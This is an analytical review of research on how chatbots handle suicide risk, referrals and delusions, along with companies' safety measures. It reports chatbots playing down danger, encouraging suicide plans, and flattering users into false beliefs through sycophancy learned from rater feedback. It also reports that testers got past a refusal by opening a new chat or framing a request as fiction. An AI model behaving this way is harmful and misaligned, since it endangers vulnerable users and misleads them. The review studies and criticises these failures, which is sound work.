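Professional opinion may also differ from the true risk. Jane is fictional, so the estimates can't be checked against an outcome, and clinicians' assessments are poor at predicting suicide attempts in real patients. About 60% of the 379 professionals were interns, had not begun an internship or worked in professions that don't require one. They also disagreed with each other. If their estimates followed a bell curve, the typical professional was about 0.8 standard deviations from the average, and the May version of GPT-3.5 was no further from it than that. But professionals' estimates fall on both sides of the average, whereas GPT-3.5's estimate was below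 it in all four versions, and it could give similar estimates to everyone who asked.

### Danger that users do not spell out

Jane's case describes her troubles in order, and the researchers then asked about suicide directly. Real users often only hint at suicidal thoughts. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) collected 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets and gave them to DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Scout and two small OpenAI models (GPT-5 nano and the older GPT-4o mini). Several of the models responded fairly reliably when a message stated the crisis outright, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly and often gave stock replies. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful answers, while the other three gave them much more often. Another AI model rated the replies, following instructions from psychologists.

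Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on less obvious signs of danger in *Large language models for late-life depression*. They wrote 90 questions that an older person or a relative might ask, a third of which were high-risk and called for emergency help. For example, an older person may show suicidal intent by putting their affairs in order, and sudden confusion may be a medical emergency that looks like depression. In July 2026 the team put the questions to ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant), Gemini (3.5 Flash) and Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro), from the Chinese company ByteDance. Psychiatrists rated the replies without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

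| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies to 30 low-risk questions | 28 | 27 | 24 |
| Acceptable replies to 30 high-risk questions | 19 | 15 | 11 |
| High-risk replies that advised less urgent care than needed | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| High-risk replies with a major safety error | 4 | 6 | 10 |

All three chatbots did worse as the danger rose. The most common major error was failing to recognize a suicide risk or to treat it as urgent. Elyoseph and Levkovich warned about this kind of misjudgment in 2023, and it persists in models several generations newer.

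The rates are uncertain because each group had only 30 questions. ChatGPT's five insufficiently urgent replies are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 34%. The team also made the set deliberately difficult, so the rates don't apply to everyday questions. Every high-risk question called for emergency care, so a chatbot that sent everybody to the emergency department would have given no insufficiently urgent replies to those questions. The three chatbots weren't doing that, since they advised care that was too urgent in only 8% to 11% of replies across the full set.

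The chatbots could also give different advice when asked the same question on another day. When Xiao and colleagues repeated 30 of the questions in new conversations, the practical advice was essentially the same for 27 of them with ChatGPT, 25 with Gemini and 22 with Doubao. In two cases Doubao contradicted its earlier advice. A user who asks only once cannot tell whether the chatbot would give the same advice again.

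### How soon chatbots referred users in 2023

The main early study of the second task, acting on the danger, is Heston's *Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression* (2023). Heston tested 25 mental health "agents" on FlowGPT, a website where people shared chatbots they had made by giving GPT-3.5 written instructions. The sample included every agent that came up in a search for "mental health" and offered counseling-style conversation.

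Heston put each agent through two scripts, sending the next message regardless of the agent's reply. The first script had four messages, beginning with "I am depressed" and ending with one suggesting that the user might be preparing for suicide. The second had nine, taken from the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. In each of these, the user reported having a symptom "nearly every day".

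Heston recorded when the agent first recommended human help and when it shut the conversation down, meaning that it replied only with a firm instruction to get such help:

| | Mean | Median | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| First referral, four-message script | 1.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown, four-message script | 3.72 | 4 | 4 |
| First referral, PHQ-9 script | 3.92 | 2 | 1 |
| Shutdown, PHQ-9 script | 8.32 | 9 | 9 |

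The PHQ-9 scores each of nine symptoms from 0 (absent) to 3 (nearly every day), for a maximum of 27. Every symptom in the script occurred nearly every day, so each message added 3 points, and Heston multiplied the message number by three to get the score. A first referral after message 4 corresponds to a score of 12, or moderate depression, and a shutdown after message 9 corresponds to 27, the maximum. (The paper's abstract gives 25 for the shutdown, which is three times the mean message number.) Heston concluded that the agents were slow to escalate and delayed referrals to a potentially dangerous point.

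That conclusion is too strong for two reasons. First, the mean misrepresents the typical agent. At least half of the agents had referred the user by about the second message, for a score of 6, and the most common point of referral was the first message. Three agents recommended a human counselor in their opening greeting. For the mean to reach 3.92, the slower half must have averaged roughly message 6 or later. One agent never referred the user in either script.

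The conversion is also misleading because the simulated user is equally depressed throughout, and only the amount of the questionnaire the agent has seen increases. The messages follow the order of the questionnaire, which puts thoughts of death or self-harm last. An agent that recommended help after message 4 had received messages about lost interest, low mood, poor sleep and tiredness, but nothing about suicide, so its recommendation seems reasonably early. If Heston had put the suicidal thoughts first, an agent that responded to them immediately would have done so at a "score" of only 3.

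The PHQ-9 script ended with message 9, where the user first disclosed suicidal thoughts. An agent that shut down after that message had reacted to the first mention, so the script can't show that agents were slow to respond to suicidal thoughts.

Other results are more reliable because they don't depend on the scoring. Only two of the 25 agents named a suicide hotline when they shut down. A person in crisis who reads "please seek professional help" still has to work out whom to call. The shutdown messages were so similar that Heston attributed them to safeguards in ChatGPT itself, which suggests the agents' creators added little protection of their own.

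After shutting down, 22 agents resumed the conversation when the script returned to its milder opening messages. Heston counts this as a danger, but it's not clear that refusing to talk would be safer. For someone with nobody else to talk to, a chatbot that stops responding could make the distress worse. A counselor would keep talking while trying to connect the person with help. Heston did not test whether resuming the conversation made anyone more or less safe.

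### Referrals since 2023

Chatbots still often failed to name a crisis line in May 2024, when Scholich and colleagues compared them with therapists. In one of the two scenarios, a user with depression and social anxiety eventually mentioned suicidal thoughts. Only three of seven chatbots gave a specific phone number. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave one before the user mentioned suicide, while Claude 3 Sonnet and a Character.AI chatbot missed their first opportunity and gave one in their next reply. GPT-4, Replika, Pi and Chai gave no number.

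The therapists' criticism of the replies from GPT-4, Replika and Pi went beyond the missing numbers. In an emergency, a therapist asks bluntly whether the person has a plan and the means to carry it out, and how strongly they intend to. The chatbots didn't assess the risk in this way. Pi wrote "please don't do that", and Replika wrote that there were "many reasons to stick around". The therapists also noticed that the chatbots gave firm instructions about a relationship problem, where a therapist would ask questions, but became vague when the user was in danger, where a therapist would become firm.

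By September 2026, general-purpose models almost always referred users to outside help, at least when users said plainly that they were suicidal. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The opening disclosures ranged from a wish never to wake up to an intention to act that day. The chatbots' first replies recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations and asked about the user's safety in 73%. Nearly all of these first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line.

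The comparison with Heston's study isn't like-for-like, because the user in that study reached the subject of suicide only at the end of the script. Even so, the increase in hotline referrals, from two agents in 25 to nearly every conversation, is too large to come only from the difference in scripts. Heston's criticism that agents didn't provide a hotline, probably the study's most solid, no longer applies to these models when the user is explicit.

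Companion apps still often fail to refer users in a crisis. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested Replika and three Character.AI characters alongside four general-purpose chatbots between May and July 2026. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, which allowed many opportunities for a referral. When the simulated user was thinking about suicide, the companion apps made a crisis referral in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. When the user was planning suicide, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%.

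### Recognizing a crisis without acting on it

Researchers can also use these tests to check whether a chatbot that recognizes risk acts on it in the same conversation. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians listed what a good reply should do in each conversation, and a panel of three AI models checked replies from 25 chatbot models against these lists.

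In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every requirement for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one requirement for directing the user to help. A reply could fail by suggesting a general crisis line when the clinician had asked for a more specific service. Most of these conversations still offered some route to human help. Only 5.5% of them offered none, which is about 2% of all the conversations in which the model fully recognized the crisis.

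The median model met 94.5% of the requirements for avoiding harmful content and 82.5% of those for recognizing the crisis, but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. The best model at calming the situation met 74.6%, so the low median doesn't seem to reflect a limit of the technology. Recognition also varied a lot between models, and Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of those requirements, which suggests that it often failed to recognize a crisis at all.

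Liao and colleagues found a much wider gap between recognizing danger and acting on it. They had a language model play six people in Singapore, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. GPT-5.4 then labeled each chatbot reply for whether it recognized the danger and for nine kinds of harmful behavior. One of the nine, playing down the danger or deflecting from it, is the closest measure in these studies to a direct count of inaccurate reassurance.

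| Chatbot | Conversations in which it fully recognized the danger | Times it played down the danger, per conversation | Conversations with five or more harmful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika and three Character.AI characters | 44–58% | 2.5–3.3 | 77–93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 2.7 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 1.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | Less than 0.1 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.4 | 10% |

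Grok usually recognized the danger but replied harmfully about as often as the companion apps. Claude recognized the danger less often than GPT-5.5 or Gemini but had the fewest conversations with repeated harm. A test that only asks a model to rate a case, as the 2023 vignette studies did, would therefore be a poor way to judge which of these chatbots is safest to talk to.

The companion apps also did worse as the danger grew. Character.AI's characters fully recognized the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those about a suicide plan. Replika played down the danger about 2.5 times per conversation when the user described suicidal thoughts and 4 times when the user described a plan. In some conversations, companion apps encouraged the user's plan. People who are attached to a companion and have few other confidants may be especially likely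 to tell it about a plan, so a bad response could be particularly harmful.

The exact percentages may be off, because GPT-5.4 was the only judge and comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the safest chatbots by its count. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the labels, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone checked the labels GPT-5.4 assigned. One reply can also receive several labels, which makes it easier to reach five. One of the Character.AI characters was designed to be a bully, although the "best friend" and "therapist" characters did about as badly. None of these problems seems large enough to explain the difference between 10% and 90%, or how rarely the companion apps mentioned a crisis service.

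### When the user declines help

A referral helps only if the person follows it, and many people in a crisis don't. Nepal and colleagues therefore had their simulated user refuse each referral, up to ten times, with replies such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you".

The chatbots were nearly identical in their first replies, but they differed sharply in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the recommendation after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. The seriousness of the user's disclosure made less difference than the chatbot they were using. On average, chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when the user had expressed an intention to act than when the user had expressed a passive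 wish to be dead.

A chatbot can keep repeating a referral without giving good care, and hearing the same hotline number ten times could feel impersonal. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral almost every time, but once the user had changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of replies.

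Chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The reply also asked about the user's safety, and it may comfort someone who feels abandoned. But it lets the chatbot stand in for human help, which is risky for a user who is becoming emotionally dependent on it.

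In all five pairs of successive chatbot versions that Nepal and colleagues could compare, the newer version persisted less. Persistence fell most in the two OpenAI pairs, by about half. The team can't tell why. Developers may have been responding to complaints that chatbots push crisis numbers on people who don't need them, or the change may be an accident of training. The team tested the models without the instructions and filters that companies add to their consumer apps, so ChatGPT or Gemini may behave differently in everyday use.

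Results for one version may not apply to the next. In September, Nepal's team tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.7, none of which were included in the studies by Liao and Xiao and their colleagues. Nepal's team did not test Replika or Character.AI, so nobody knows how companion apps respond when a user turns down a referral.

Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to get help after the user had refused, only 2% asked what was stopping them. Suicide prevention courses for the general public teach people to ask this, because they can sometimes help with the obstacle. Someone who can't face a phone call might be willing to text a crisis line, and someone who fears a stranger's reaction might let a friend sit with them while they call.

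## Agreement with false or harmful beliefs

A chatbot can play down a real danger, such as a suicide plan, or agree that an imaginary one is real, as when a user wrongly believes that the neighbors are spying on them. The usual explanation for such agreement is sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of truth or safety.

Agreement isn't sycophantic when the user is right, so a single reply often can't show whether a chatbot is sycophantic. A better test is to have both sides of a quarrel describe it to the same chatbot in separate conversations. If the chatbot blames the other side each time, its answer depends on who is asking rather than on what happened.

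### How training can reward agreement

Nobody has to design a chatbot to flatter people. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace sycophancy to a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works roughly like this:

1. The model writes replies to sample messages.
2. People score the replies for quality and safety.
3. Training adjusts the model so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

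Suppose a user writes "I'm quitting my job to trade stocks full time", and raters compare a reply that praises the user's courage with one that asks how long their savings would last. Even if raters prefer the praise only slightly more often, training on many such comparisons can push the model toward praise. Raters, like other people, tend to favor information that supports what they already believe, and they never learn whether the user ran out of money.

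Dohnány and colleagues call this a proxy failure. Developers use the score to measure how well a reply serves the user, but a reply that people like scores well even when it is bad for them.

Attempts to make chatbots kinder can have the same effect. In one study the team cites, training meant to make models more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, give false information and validate users' mistaken beliefs. Models also tend to back down too readily when challenged, so a chatbot that first disagrees with a user may agree after a few messages, even without new evidence.

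### Support without agreement

Agreement feels like support partly because the two usually come together. A friend who comforts us after an argument often takes our side too. A chatbot's agreement can also feel like an expert second opinion, because chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, and users typically underestimate how sycophantic they are.

Therapists learn to validate a feeling, which means accepting it as real and understandable, while questioning the belief behind it. Suppose a user writes, "My sister hasn't answered me in three days. She's turned the whole family against me." A sycophantic chatbot might reply, "That must hurt so much. You don't deserve a family that treats you like this." A therapist might say, "That must hurt. Have you heard from anyone else in the family this week?"

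Both replies acknowledge the hurt, which is real whatever the sister is doing. The chatbot then accepts the belief as fact based on three days of silence, which gives the user a reason not to call her sister. The therapist asks for information that could support or undermine the belief. If the user answers that her brother phoned yesterday and was friendly, she has found her own reason to doubt it.

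Flat contradiction wouldn't be much better, because the sister may really be hostile, and someone who hears "you're imagining it" is likely to stop talking. Clinicians can start with validation even when a patient has lost touch with reality. Julia Sheffield, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, recommends this approach in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) to help patients rely on clinicians and family instead of AI to make sense of their experiences.

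### How often chatbots agree

The best recent measurement comes from a study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. The 11 leading models in the study affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026). This difference is relative, so if people approved of an action in 40 cases out of 100, the models would approve in about 60.

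People's answers may not be the right standard, since strangers can judge too harshly. But the models also affirmed deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful actions, which is harder to defend.

Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, the kind of harm in the example of the two sisters. This finding is better evidence of an effect on users than a count of agreeable replies, but it concerns everyday disputes, not mental illness.

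Participants preferred the sycophantic replies and trusted them more. A company that chooses between models by asking users which they like better could therefore end up with the more sycophantic one without intending to. The 49% figure may not hold for newer models.

### Two warnings from 2023

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite evidence against it. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality, and can also occur in mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood. In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots could contribute to delusions in people prone to psychosis.

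Østergaard had two main reasons for concern. Talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, although the user knows it is a machine, and he thought this contradiction could unsettle someone already vulnerable. According to the literature review *The Parallel Consultation*, he also argued that few people understand how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoid explanations. Dolan (2025) writes in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that Østergaard saw a particular risk when a chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas.

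The editorial had no verified cases to draw on, so Østergaard made up examples, such as a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot, or one who believes they have worked out with ChatGPT how to save the planet. He based his hypothesis on clinical experience of delusions and a first impression of the technology. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he says he had tried chatbots and had a "gut feeling" that they could be risky for some patients.

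In *ChatGPT and mental healthcare*, Blease and Torous argued that a language model's answer can change with the wording of the question, and that the model can't distinguish unreliable web pages from good medical sources. They added that fast, authoritative-sounding answers could make patients and clinicians more likely to believe false information.

The article doesn't discuss sycophancy or delusions, and it describes a somewhat different problem. A chatbot that only repeated bad web pages would sometimes contradict a deluded user and sometimes agree. A sycophantic chatbot's errors tend to match what the user already thinks, which is much worse for someone whose beliefs are drifting from reality.

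As an example of harm, Blease and Torous cite the death of a Belgian man, reported in 2023. They write that transcripts show a chatbot encouraging him to end his life to help stop climate change. Such encouragement is a serious failure whatever its effect, but the transcripts can't show whether he would have lived without the chatbot. He may already have been suicidal when the conversations began, and despair about the climate may have led him to confide in it.

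The case also doesn't establish why the chatbot wrote what it did. Blease and Torous use it to illustrate the danger of unreliable training text, but a sycophantic model that went along with the man's despair could have produced the same messages.

### The feedback loop

Østergaard's hypothesis left open how a passing suspicion might become a fixed belief. Dohnány and colleagues propose that the user and the chatbot strengthen the belief in each other's messages:

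1. The user states a belief, such as "I think my manager is watching me through my laptop."
2. The chatbot affirms it, and may add a reason that the user had not thought of.
3. The user takes this as independent confirmation and returns with more conviction, perhaps with new observations that seem to fit.
4. The conversation history now contains several statements of the belief and no objections, so the model becomes more likely to write a reply that takes the belief for granted.

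The cycle then repeats, and a memory feature can carry the belief into later conversations. The paper's title refers to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány and colleagues mean that a chatbot can play the part of someone who shares the user's beliefs, and they don't claim that it has beliefs itself.

A friend could get drawn into the same pattern, but most friends eventually object, get tired or suggest seeing a doctor. A user who dislikes a chatbot's objections can tell it to behave differently or start a new conversation. As the user comes to trust and confide in the chatbot, they may also spend less time with people who would question the belief.

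Some people are probably more susceptible than others. People with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence, so one affirming reply may persuade them more than it would others. People with psychiatric diagnoses are also lonelier on average, which may lead to longer conversations with a chatbot.

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument because it depends on what happens in the user's mind. Earlier experiments found that biased AI systems can shift people's judgments, but they didn't test chatbots or delusions. The role of attachment is also uncertain. In one study of general knowledge questions, seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in people's answers better than seeing it as conscious did, so a chatbot may be able to mislead users who don't think of it as a friend. Dohnány and colleagues describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

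### Tests with simulated users

To test the loop, the same team ran 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia, who began by saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch and that it felt intentional. The other played the chatbot with one of six assigned personalities, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and a third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

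More paranoid messages from the chatbot tended to precede more paranoid messages from the user (coefficient 0.374), and vice versa (0.450). The analysis controlled for how paranoid each side had already been, so paranoid characters staying paranoid doesn't fully explain the result.

The simulation shows only that the loop can occur in text. The researchers instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so we can't use those conversations to estimate how often an ordinary chatbot would do so. The simulated user was also a language model, and it may have adapted to the conversation for the same reasons as the chatbot. A real person might close the app, or mention the lunch to a colleague and learn that the invitation had gone to the wrong address.

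Ten turns is also short compared with the cases in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, which describes a minority of users who seem to drift toward delusions over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. A safety test that scores one reply at a time could miss this drift, because each reply may go only a little further than the one before.

Diel and colleagues describe a study by Yeung and colleagues that tested how chatbots respond to signs of psychosis. In scripted conversations, simulated users expressed increasingly delusional thoughts. The models reinforced these delusions to varying degrees, and did so more when the user only hinted at them. Chatbots have a similar weakness with indirect signs of suicide risk.

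A study in *JAMA Psychiatry* compared several versions of ChatGPT. According to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*, a digest for clinicians, all of them often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic messages and did significantly worse with these than with other messages. Newer versions did somewhat better, but the risk was still clinically concerning.

### Evidence from patients

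None of the seven articles on delusions in the review by Diel and colleagues measured what happened to patients. Six were conceptual, and the seventh was the study by Yeung and colleagues. Several reports on real people have appeared since the review's search ended.

The press had been describing such people for some time. Dolan summarizes a New York Times report about a Manhattan accountant who asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. It allegedly told him that he was a soul sent to wake others from a false system, encouraged him to stop his medication and said he could fly if he fully believed it. He spent up to 16 hours a day talking to it before he realized something was wrong. The story closely matches the proposed loop, but journalists look for striking stories and usually can't examine a person's psychiatric history as a clinician would.

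After the 2023 editorial, Østergaard also began hearing from users and relatives who described similar episodes. In 2025 he reported that monthly views of the editorial had risen from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June, around the time of news coverage about an update that critics said had made ChatGPT too flattering. The views measure interest in the subject and are weak evidence of how many people became ill.

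Clinical case reports provide more medical detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who used a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot described his symptoms as part of an AI-enhanced spiritual awakening, and this idea became a considerable part of his delusions. The report includes what the chatbot wrote, so readers don't have to rely on the patient's memory. However, the clinicians attributed the psychosis to drugs, so it is hard to isolate the chatbot's contribution.

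Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports on an analysis of a large collection of chats in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. These were real conversations, so the behavior isn't just a product of artificial test messages. But the analysis covered delusional users, so it can't show how often chatbots reinforce such beliefs in other people.

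Two groups have searched hospital records. In Denmark, Østergaard's team screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of the patients, 11 of whom had worsening delusions. Others had problems such as suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Some patients seemed to benefit from chatbots, for instance by using them to understand their symptoms.

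At Vanderbilt, clinicians had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Their study covered 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. Psychiatric News reports these results:

| | Psychosis linked to chatbot use | Delusions about AI, no evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 |
| In their first episode of psychosis | 61% | 29% |

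The chatbot had made existing symptoms worse in 64% of the cases linked to chatbot use and was the subject of the delusion in 21%. It rarely set off new symptoms.

The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone in the Vanderbilt study, and the 11 Danish patients whose delusions worsened are about 0.02% of those screened. Neither figure is a reliable rate. Clinicians don't always ask about chatbots or record the answer, so both searches probably missed cases. They may also have counted patients whose delusions would have worsened anyway. The Danish group was looking for evidence for its leader's hypothesis, and the Vanderbilt study used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

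Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have fallen after that date. The difference suggests that GPT-4o may have contributed, but more people were using chatbots by then and clinicians were paying more attention to them. Østergaard thinks that greater awareness also explains part of the increase in the Danish records.

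Some news coverage makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) ran under a headline announcing new research that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms". The paper it covered, *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), reviews existing literature and contains no new data. It argues that simulated empathy and excessive validation can amplify harmful beliefs, and separates mechanisms with direct evidence from those that remain hypotheses. The argument is useful, but counting the paper as a further finding of harm would count the earlier studies twice.

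### Which comes first

People may use chatbots more because they are already becoming ill. Early psychosis is confusing, and Sheffield describes these patients as "hungry for answers". Before chatbots were common, people in a first episode of psychosis often typed questions about their strange experiences into search engines, according to research that Diel and colleagues cite. Mania could also lead to long conversations, since people in a manic state sleep little and have a lot to say.

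Delusions also tend to borrow from the technology of the day. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using it show that a chatbot can be the subject of a delusion without causing it. The high share of first episodes among the users could mean that chatbots are especially harmful early in the illness, or that people at that stage are especially likely to consult them.

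Illness could therefore explain much of the link between heavy use and psychosis. But it doesn't account for replies that endorse a delusion, and the same person can be affected by both. Someone might turn to a chatbot because they feel that something is wrong, then become more certain of a false explanation because the chatbot agrees with it. Similarly, mania keeps people awake and lack of sleep makes mania worse, so a chatbot that is available all night could do harm by keeping users awake, even if it never agreed with anything they believed.

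The evidence reasonably supports the claim that chatbots sometimes worsen delusions in people who are ill or becoming ill. The evidence that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker. Even the 64% figure depends on how researchers interpreted medical records, and psychosis often gets worse without a chatbot. "AI psychosis", the popular name for these cases, is not an established diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Østergaard is "quite certain" of a causal link, but calls his own opinion uninteresting until someone tests it.

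Dated chat histories would help clinicians judge whether a chatbot started a patient's illness. If the patient's first odd beliefs appear in messages to relatives before any long conversations with a chatbot, the chatbot probably didn't start the illness, though it may have made it worse. Clinicians often lack these histories, since a patient may mention using a chatbot without revealing what they told it.

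Østergaard has also called for experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees. Giving people with early psychosis a chatbot that endorses their delusions would be unethical. But researchers could recruit patients who already use one, randomly give half of them a version that agrees less readily, and compare both groups' symptoms over the following months.

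## Safety measures that companies adopt voluntarily

When clinicians raised their concerns in 2023, few laws dealt specifically with chatbots that give emotional support. Users' protection depended mostly on what each company chose to build into its product. Companies have added a good deal since then, and most of it falls into eight types:

| Measure | What triggers it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
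| Disclaimer | Signing up, or just opening a chat | A notice that the chatbot makes mistakes or does not replace therapy |
| Reminder that it is a machine | Opening a chat, or a set amount of time | A line stating that the character is not a real person |
| Crisis-line message | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A phone number, link or button for a crisis service |
| Distress classifier | Any message, since it runs in the background | Usually nothing, unless it sets off another measure |
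| Refusal | A request for something dangerous | A statement that the chatbot can't help, often with a referral |
| Break prompt | A long session, such as an hour | A question about whether to continue |
| Age check | Signing up, or signs that the user is a minor | A request for a birth date or selfie, or a restricted version |
| Parental controls | A parent and a teenager linking their accounts | Quiet hours and disabled features for the teenager, and sometimes an alert for the parent |

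### How the measures fail

Disclaimers are the cheapest measure and probably the weakest. On an undated page about safety, Replika's team writes that the app tells new users it does not replace therapy and that they should not use it in a crisis. Someone in a crisis may have read this months earlier, if at all. The app also has a "Get Help" button with nine options, including "I am having a panic attack", and most of them start a script that therapists helped to write. The scripts may well be useful, but they make it hard to believe that the app isn't meant for difficult moments.

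Character.AI began reminding users more prominently that the AI is not a real person, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, while its voice calls made the characters seem more real. Many attached users already know they are talking to an AI. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could even deepen the distress of isolated people. They think the risk depends on the conversation. A reminder may do little harm during small talk but hurt someone who has just written that they have nobody else. This is plausible, but they call for research to test it.

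Anthropic shows Claude users a crisis-line banner that lets them call a helpline or chat with a trained person, using a directory that covers more than 170 countries. But Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, cite research showing that although crisis lines help those who call, few people call when a number appears out of context. The message may also fail to appear for ordinary reasons, such as a usage limit. Hepburn, in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, describes telling an earlier version of Claude "I'm suicidal, I need help right now" and getting a notice that no more messages were available until 1 p.m.

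Many of the other measures depend on a classifier, a smaller program that reads the conversation and labels it. Replika's labels every message, whether from the user or the chatbot, as safe, unsafe, romantic, insulting or about self-harm. If the classifier misses a message, the measures that depend on it aren't triggered. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, cite a test on young people's conversations with AI in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky exchanges. Human oversight doesn't necessarily fix this, because reviewers may see only what the classifier flags. When testers tried Alongside, an app that lets school counselors monitor students' wellbeing, it labeled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", according to Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*.

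Refusals are easy to get around if the chatbot loses the context that prompted them. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports tests of Claude that the nonprofit Common Sense Media ran in January and February 2026, using accounts that posed as teenagers. After a tester showed signs of suicidal thoughts, Claude refused to give information about harmful substances and offered crisis resources. When the tester opened a new chat and asked again, Claude answered in detail. Presenting a request as fiction also got around refusals. An ordinary teenager might try either approach, or use one by accident.

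Break prompts rely on the user's willingness to stop. Character.AI notifies people after an hour, and ChatGPT shows a reminder during long sessions, but users can dismiss either with one tap. Nobody outside the companies appears to have measured whether the prompts shorten sessions, let alone whether they help the people who find it hardest to leave.

For years, most age checks only asked users their age. The Mozilla Foundation notes that Italy's data protection authority criticized Replika in February 2023 for having no way to verify age. Anthropic requires Claude users to confirm that they are adults, and says it disables accounts confirmed to belong to minors. But Common Sense Media's testers could keep chatting even after giving substantial evidence that they were teenagers. Anthropic's review may take longer than the test did, though a teenager in distress could have many conversations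 in the meantime.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT now uses a model to estimate users' ages from how old their account is, when they are usually active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they gave. Users who are probably minors get a version that limits sensitive content and excludes romantic role-play. Adults whom the model misclassifies can prove their age with a selfie. When the company is unsure of a user's age, it defaults to the restricted version. It gave no error rate, so we can't tell how many teenagers the model classifies as adults.

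Parental controls protect only teenagers whose parents use them. Firstpost's *Worried about what your kids are using ChatGPT for?* reports that only 10% of parents had enabled parental controls on their children's Instagram accounts. In ChatGPT, the teenager also has to accept an invitation to link accounts. Parents can't read the conversations, but they may get an alert in what OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* calls "limited situations". This is a reasonable compromise, since a teenager who expects a parent to read everything may not confide in anyone.

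Two small tests of ChatGPT's safety alerts had conflicting results. Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, repeatedly used language that should have triggered an alert, but none arrived. In June 2026, AirDroid received alerts within two minutes. OpenAI may have improved the system in between, or the testers may have used different wording. Both tests come from sellers of rival parental-control software, who have a reason to find fault, so AirDroid's favorable result is perhaps more credible.

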